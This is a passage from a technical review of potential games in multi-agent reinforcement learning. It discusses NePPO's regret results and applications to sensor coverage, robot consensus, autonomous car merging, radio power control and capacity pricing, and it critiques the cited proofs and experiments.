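If training in the third step succeeds, no agent can raise Φ by changing its own policy. The fall in Φ is then never negative, so Fᵢ is at least as large as agent i's gain from deviating. If every Fᵢ is at most α, then π is an α-equilibrium. The proof does not require Φ to match the agents' incentives anywhere else.

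One test used this game:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The candidates for Φ were weighted averages of the two players' payoffs. With equal weights, Φ is highest at A2–B1, where it is 1.125. If player 1 switches to A1, their payoff rises by 0.5 and Φ falls by 0.125, so player 1's score is 0.625. With a weight of 0.75 on player 1's payoff, Φ is highest at A1–B1, which is an equilibrium, so both players' scores are zero. NePPO settled at about this weight, although the game has no exact potential.

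Kalanther and colleagues compared NePPO with two standard methods. In IPPO, each agent learns from its own reward alone. MAPPO trains all agents to maximise their total reward. The next table covers a family of games that begins with the one above and gradually turns into matching pennies. It shows the maximum regret, the most any agent could gain by deviating.

| Degree of conflict | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (matching pennies) |
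|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | no result |
| IPPO | 0 | 0 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | 0.011 |
| NePPO | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0 |

NePPO succeeded in matching pennies even though that game has no potential. The function used in these tests was Φ = −(x − p)² − (y − q)², where x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing their second actions, and p and q are the adjustable parameters. Maximising this Φ sets x to p and y to q, so NePPO was searching directly for a pair of probabilities with low regret. This is easy with two numbers but would be much harder with the policies of many agents.

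The larger test was Simple World Comm, a simulated world with six agents. Some collect food while others chase them, and a lead chaser can see everyone and signal its team. Φ was a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with weights that depended on the state. The maximum regret was 11.14 for NePPO, 23.90 for IPPO and 51.78 for MAPPO. A fourth method, MADDPG, did not converge stably.

This result is promising, but it comes from only one environment, and at least one agent could still gain about 11 by deviating. The true regret may be higher, because the estimate relies on training a best response, and training may not find the best one. NePPO also has no proof of convergence yet, and each iteration trains the agents under two versions of Φ, which can take a lot of compute.

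### A near potential can be far from the objective

A small distance from a potential game limits how much agents can gain by deviating after learning, but it does not guarantee a high value of the global objective W. The prisoner's dilemma has a distance of zero and a potentialness of 1.00, yet both players defect. Neither measure depends on the nonstrategic part of the payoffs, which contains the harm each player's defection does to the other. Two games can therefore be at a distance of zero from each other and have the same equilibria, but differ greatly in W at those equilibria.

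NePPO's first test game shows the same difference on a smaller scale. The players' total payoff is 2 at the equilibrium NePPO found and 2.25 at A2–B1, where MAPPO ended. If W is the total payoff and the agents are programmed, the designer should prefer MAPPO's result despite its regret of 0.5, because no agent will act on that regret. If the players pursue their own payoffs, player 1 will switch to A1 and the total will fall to 2 anyway.

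Even when the nearby game's potential is W, small errors can add up to a large loss, as in the communication failures that Brown and colleagues studied. If player 1's estimates of its payoffs are wrong by at most ε, the agents are in effect playing a game within 2ε of one whose potential is W. If player 1 knew ε and ignored estimated gains of 2ε or less, each of its moves would raise W, though the agents could still stop at a poor equilibrium.

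A designer who wants high W therefore has to build it into the nearby potential. Kalanther and colleagues suggest making Φ the system's objective plus a small learned correction, which would favour equilibria where the objective is high. In earlier work on wireless power control, Candogan and colleagues instead approximated the game with a nearby potential game and used it to set prices that keep learning agents close to a socially optimal point.

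## Uses in coordinating sensors, vehicles, radio and power

Potential games are easiest to put to work when the objective W splits into parts that each involve only a few agents.

### Sensors that cover an area

The two robots at sites A and B are a small case of sensor coverage. In larger versions, an event can happen at any of many places, and a sensor may fail to detect it. If place r has value v(r), and sensor i detects an event there with probability pᵢ(r) independently of the others, then

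W = Σᵣ v(r) · [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ(r))].

*A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) describes a design in which each sensor's utility is its marginal contribution to W, so W is the potential. Each place r adds v(r) times the probability that only this sensor detects the event. If two sensors cover a place with value 1 and each detects events with probability 0.8, W is 0.96 and each sensor's utility is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) uses marginal contributions for fixed sensors that choose their range. A longer range uses more energy, and the baseline action is to switch off.

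Other payoff rules can also work when sensors differ in quality. Marden and Wierman give three conditions that guarantee an equilibrium if each sensor chooses one place. First, the sensors must have a fixed order of strength, in which a stronger sensor never receives less than a weaker one at the same place. Second, a stronger sensor must never gain when a weaker one joins it. Third, sharing a place must never raise the weaker sensor's payoff as a fraction of the stronger one's. The sensors can then choose in order, strongest first, and none will want to change later. Marden and Wierman left open whether these games have a potential.

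*Distributed coverage games for mobile visual sensor networks* (Zhu and Martinez, 2010) studies cameras on a grid. At each step, a camera can move to a neighbouring square and change its direction and zoom. It learns a square's value only by looking at it. Cameras that see the same square split its value equally. Each camera's utility is its total share minus its energy use, which is taken to equal the area it sees. The potential is Rosenthal's formula minus the total energy use. Zhu and Martinez do not consider this potential a natural measure of coverage, since a square worth 10 counts as 15 when two cameras see it. They prefer the sum of the utilities, which is the value of all the squares in view minus the total energy use.

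Zhu and Martinez propose one learning rule for each target. Under the first, a camera repeats the better of its last two actions but sometimes experiments with another. They prove that the cameras reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1. The second rule is meant to maximize the sum of the utilities. It subtracts from a camera's payoff what the camera takes from the others, but the formula also subtracts the value of squares that no other camera sees. This leaves only the change in energy cost, so the cameras would just save energy. The correction should cover only squares that another camera also sees, which would leave the camera's marginal contribution. The 2010 paper contains proofs but no tests.

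In *Payoff-based Inhomogeneous Partially Irrational Play for Potential Game Theoretic Cooperative Control*, Goto, Hatanaka and Fujita (2011) tested a similar game on four real wheeled robots, which moved around a 2.7 by 1.8 metre field divided into 54 squares. The robots also split each square's value equally, but had no energy cost. The designers chose Rosenthal's potential as the objective because, they argued, a second reading improves accuracy, though by less than the first. By that standard, the two robots that both end up at site A serve the objective well. The same utilities can therefore be aligned or misaligned with the objective, depending on how much a second visit is worth.

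Each robot remembers its last two actions and payoffs. If its payoff has not fallen, it usually repeats its latest action. If its payoff has fallen by Δ, it usually goes back, but it keeps the worse action with probability

(1 − ε) · κ · ε^Δ,

where ε is the chance of experimenting and κ is a constant. With the experiment's settings of ε = 0.15 and κ = 0.5, a robot accepts a loss of 0.1 about 35 percent of the time and a loss of 0.5 about 16 percent of the time. Goto and colleagues prove that the robots reach the highest potential if ε falls on a certain schedule. On this field without obstacles, ε would need more than 10²⁹ rounds to fall to 0.15 on that schedule, so the experiments kept it fixed.

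In the main test, the valuable squares lay behind a diagonal row of obstacles, and the robots started in the opposite corner without knowing where to go. With Zhu and Martinez's first rule, three of the four robots had not reached the valuable area after 700 steps, and none of the three could gain by moving alone. With the new rule, all four reached it. Goto and colleagues show one run with each rule and report similar results in several others. In a second test, the valuable area moved and the robots followed it.

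This is good evidence that accepting occasional losses helps robots leave a poor equilibrium, at least on a small field. It is weaker evidence about distributed sensing, because an overhead camera tracked the robots for a computer, a separate check stopped moves that would have caused collisions, and the squares' values came from a formula instead of a measurement.

### Sensors that gather related information

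Coverage treats each place separately, but a temperature reading in one place also tells a forecaster something about the temperature nearby. Choi and Lee (2014), in *A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks*, therefore use mutual information as the objective. This measures how much a set of readings Z reduces uncertainty about some quantity V, such as next week's weather in a city. Each sensor chooses where to measure within its own region, and its utility is the information that its reading adds to everyone else's:

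Uᵢ = I(V; Zᵢ | Z₋ᵢ) = I(V; Z) − I(V; Z₋ᵢ).

This is a marginal contribution, so the total information is an exact potential.

The sensors learned by joint strategy fictitious play with inertia. Choi and Lee's first simulation used a simplified weather model. Six or nine drones acted as the sensors, and each chose one place over an ocean to measure, to improve a forecast for another region 60 hours later. The sensors settled within 20 rounds on optimal or nearly optimal choices. They did better than a sequential method in which each sensor chooses once, taking account only of those before it. When the sensors responded only to each other's latest choices, their choices cycled without settling.

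In the second simulation, three drones started from the same point and tried to locate a target in a 40-metre square using only distance measurements. With the game, they spread out at roughly equal angles, which suits three drones. Under the sequential method, the first two flew in opposite directions, which would have been ideal for only two drones. When each drone ignored the others, all three went in similar directions. The game needed an average of 7.1 mutual information calculations, compared with hundreds for an exhaustive search.

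These problems were small enough to find the optimum by checking every option, so the results could be compared with the true optimum. But good results here do not guarantee good equilibria elsewhere. Suppose V is whether two switches are in the same position, so that a sensor reading one switch gives no information about V unless the other switch is also read. If neither sensor is reading a switch, neither gains by starting to, so both can stay at an equilibrium that provides no information. The one-half guarantee for coverage does not apply to this example because the second reading adds more information than the first.

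Choi and Lee also assume that every sensor has information about how all the possible readings are related and what the other sensors have chosen, so they do not call the method fully decentralised. *Efficient sensor network planning method using approximate potential game* (2017) considers sensors that take account only of their neighbours. This can give a worse result than the sequential method, because sensors that are not neighbours may still collect overlapping information.

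### Robots that meet and cars that merge

In a consensus problem, a group has to agree on something, such as a meeting point. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (Marden, Arslan and Shamma, 2009) shows how to write such problems as potential games. If each robot's utility is minus the sum of its squared distances to its neighbours, the potential is minus the sum of the squared distances over all neighbouring pairs, with each pair counted once. A robot that moves changes only the distances to its own neighbours, so its utility and the potential change by the same amount.

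*A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* describes how the same formula works for mobile relays that pass data from a fixed source to a fixed destination. If a relay is 4 metres along a 10-metre line between the two, its squared distances to them add up to 16 + 36 = 52. Moving to the middle lowers the sum to 50, so the relay's utility and the potential both rise by 2.

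On open ground, each robot's best response is to move to the average position of its neighbours. If chains of neighbours connect the whole group, the robots can all be playing best responses only when they are in the same place. Obstacles can prevent them from meeting. Two robots facing each other across a long wall may stay there forever if they can take only one step at a time, because a step along the wall by either robot increases the distance between them. Marden, Arslan and Shamma extend learning rules to agents with restricted moves like these. According to Goto and colleagues, one such rule can keep agents at the highest potential for as large a share of the time as the designer chooses, but the agents must move one at a time and know the utility their other actions would have given.

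Cars do not share a goal in this way, but a designer can still give them rewards that concern pairs of cars. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set three conditions for a Markov potential game:

- A car's reward can include terms that depend only on its own state and action, such as a penalty for straying from its desired speed.
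- It can include terms that involve one other car, such as a penalty for getting too close, if both cars receive the same amount.
- Each car's movement must depend only on its own controls.

The potential at each step is the sum of all the cars' own terms, plus each shared term counted once.

These conditions are not quite enough to guarantee an exact potential. The proof assumes that the other cars' paths stay the same when one car changes its policy, but the cars in the study observe the cars ahead and behind and respond to them. Suppose car 1 brakes, and car 2, following at its own desired speed of 15 metres per second, slows to 13. Car 2's penalty is the square of the difference between its actual and desired speeds, so it loses 4. That loss counts in the potential but not in car 1's reward, so the two no longer change by the same amount. An exact potential would require cars that do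 not react to one another, which would defeat the purpose of having them observe their neighbours.

The training method does not depend on this result. Yan and Liu trained one neural network, shared by all the cars, to raise the potential directly, which in effect gave the cars a team objective. But the gap in the proof removes the assurance that no car could do better by driving differently.

The test was a forced merge, in which a car on a slip road had to join a single lane between eight other cars. Each car chose its acceleration, and the rewards covered speed, comfort and two kinds of near miss. Yan and Liu compared the trained network with a single-agent version, in which only the merging car learned. They used 500 simulated cases with three kinds of surrounding traffic, and 100 cases from recorded traffic on the I-80 motorway. The figures are averages over five training runs.

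| Surrounding traffic | Merging car | Collisions | Smallest gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same trained network | Game | 0 of 500 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 0.50 |
| Same trained network | Single agent | 0 of 500 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 3.01 |
| Standard driver model | Game | 0 of 500 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 0.58 |
| Standard driver model | Single agent | 0 of 500 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 2.98 |
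| Constant speed | Game | 15.4 of 500 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| Constant speed | Single agent | 15.6 of 500 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Recorded | Game | 0 of 100 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Recorded | Single agent | 3.6 of 100 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 1.73 |
| Recorded | Human driver | 0 of 100 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 1.13 |

The clearest benefit is smoother driving. In simulated traffic, the two networks had almost the same number of collisions, and both crashed in about 3 percent of cases when the other cars did not react. They differed in safety only in the recorded traffic, where the other cars could not respond to the newcomer either. Even there, no collisions in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The comparison also leaves out other methods that train all the cars together, so it does not show how much the potential contributed. Yan and Liu have not yet tested the network in real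 cars.

In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) used the same nine-car merge to train a starting policy that can adapt to new traffic in one or a few gradient steps. They report that it adapted faster than ordinary pretrained policies. They also prove that the choice of starting policies is a potential game if each car adapts without regard to the others' policies. In the method they tested, each car's gradient steps do depend on the others' policies, so the proof does not cover it.

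### Radio and power under shared limits

Users of a power cable or a radio channel often affect one another through a single limit. Suppose two households charge electric cars from a cable that can carry 7 kilowatts. Household 1 values a charging rate of p₁ at 6 · ln(1 + p₁), and household 2 values p₂ at 3 · ln(1 + p₂). The sum of these values, W, is highest, at 14.0, when household 1 gets 5 kilowatts and household 2 gets 2.

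Each household's utility depends only on its own charging, so W is an exact potential. But if household 2 plugs in first and takes all 7 kilowatts, W stays at only 6.2, because household 1 cannot take any power and household 2 does not want to give any up. For the same reason, every division that uses the whole cable is an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) notes that researchers know far less about computing equilibria under limits of this kind, even in potential games.

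A shadow price solves the problem in this example. It is the rate at which the best attainable W would rise if the limit were loosened slightly, here 1 per kilowatt. When each household pays this price for its power, household 1 chooses 5 kilowatts and household 2 chooses 2 kilowatts, without either knowing anything about the other. The game with the price has the potential W − (p₁ + p₂), which has a single maximum at the best division.

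The cable's operator does not need to know the households' values to find the price z. It can raise the price when demand exceeds the capacity C and lower it when there is capacity to spare:

new z = max(0, z + η · (total demand − C)).

At a price of 0.5, the households want 16 kilowatts, which is 9 over the limit. With η = 0.05, the price rises to 0.95, then to 0.97, and approaches 1. With η = 0.5, it jumps to 5 and demand falls to 0.2 kilowatts. Demand can exceed the limit before the price settles, so a real cable would still need a way to disconnect households.

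*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) extends this to several constraints on traffic over a network's resources. It adds a fixed price for each resource to the usual congestion toll. In the earlier example of a continuous flow of 4 units, the wide road takes 4 minutes and the narrow one takes x minutes when x units use it. If no more than 1 unit may use the narrow road, drivers there pay an extra price of 2. Their delay, toll and extra price add up to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, the same as on the wide road. An extra price can be negative, for example when a constraint requires a minimum flow.

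A game with shadow prices does not always have a potential. *Harnessing Individual Motivation for Collective Efficiency* (2026) describes a scheme that pays each participant a unit price for its contribution to a task, and proves that the only equilibrium is the optimum. The uniqueness proof relies on an assumption about the game.

Smith, Dong and Yang (2025), in *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*, apply the idea to radio. Each device chooses its transmission power, and its utility is the value of the messages it delivers minus a price for power. A message gets through with probability

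exp(−(κ/γ)^β),

where γ is the strength of the signal compared with interference and noise, and κ and β are constants. A device can measure γ itself, and the 2017 wireless standard IEEE 802.15.8 includes a control loop that raises or lowers power using a curve of this kind.

Smith and colleagues state that the sum of the utilities is an exact potential. Their proof leaves out the effect of one device's power on the others, so it holds only without interference. Suppose two devices each transmit at a power of 1, with κ = 1, β = 2, noise of 0.1, and a quarter of each device's power reaching the other's receiver. Each delivers 88 percent of its messages. If device 1 doubles its power, its delivery rate rises to 97 percent and the other's falls to 70 percent. Device 1 gains if the price of power is low, but the sum of the utilities falls. The price would have to reflect the harm each device does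 to its neighbours to align the devices, and a single public price cannot do that when the harm differs between devices.

They tested their utility design on a simulated supply chain with 50 suppliers, processors and retailers, who chose how much to produce and received one public signal of scarcity. The paper's table reports medians over 100 runs of 500 rounds. In one setting, W ended 6.0 below a central planner's result with the new design and 8.0 below it with a simpler price-based method. The new design never exceeded capacity in the last 125 rounds, while the simpler method did so in about half of them. The paper's text gives the gaps as 6.2 and 9.4, but the ranking is the same. No method came within the target of 0.001.

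The comparison also favours the new design because its agents maximise utilities that use the same curve the experimenters used to calculate W, while the simpler method's agents maximise a different formula. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of the price from the effect of giving agents the right objective.

Smith and colleagues also model a market in which software agents bid for computing capacity. The market adjusts its price by the same rule as the cable's operator. This rule suits the market better than it suits radio, because once the price is set, an agent's payoff depends on its own allocation. Each bidder is a utility formula with an update rule, so the model does not test how language-model agents would share a resource. The paper proposes the same approach for electricity demand, using prices to encourage customers to shift their use, but does not test it.

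### How the cases compare

The way W splits up largely determines what each agent has to know.

| Case | Parts of W | What an agent must know | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras (Zhu and Martinez) | Squares | Values in view, number of cameras sharing them | None, proofs only |
| Four robots (Goto and colleagues) | Squares | Values in view, number of robots sharing them | Laboratory |
| Weather and tracking (Choi and Lee) | No natural split | How all readings are related, everyone's choices | Simulation |
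| Merging cars (Yan and Liu) | Cars and pairs of cars | Gaps and speeds of the cars ahead and behind | Simulation, recorded traffic |
| Supply chain (Smith and colleagues) | Agents, with shared limits | Own costs and supply, a public signal | Simulation |

When W is a sum over places, an agent can ignore everything outside its range. When W is a sum over pairs, it needs to track only the agents it affects. A shared limit involves every agent, but a single price can give them the information they need if a unit of use has the same effect on the limit whoever uses it. None of these simplifications works when W is mutual information, and the loss from leaving out distant sensors can exceed the gain from using the game.

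The table lists the information an agent needs while running, but training can require much more. The merging cars used only local observations while driving, but the training program calculated the potential from the states of all nine cars. Only the test with four robots used physical equipment, in an area of less than five square metres, and none of the tests took place under real operating conditions.
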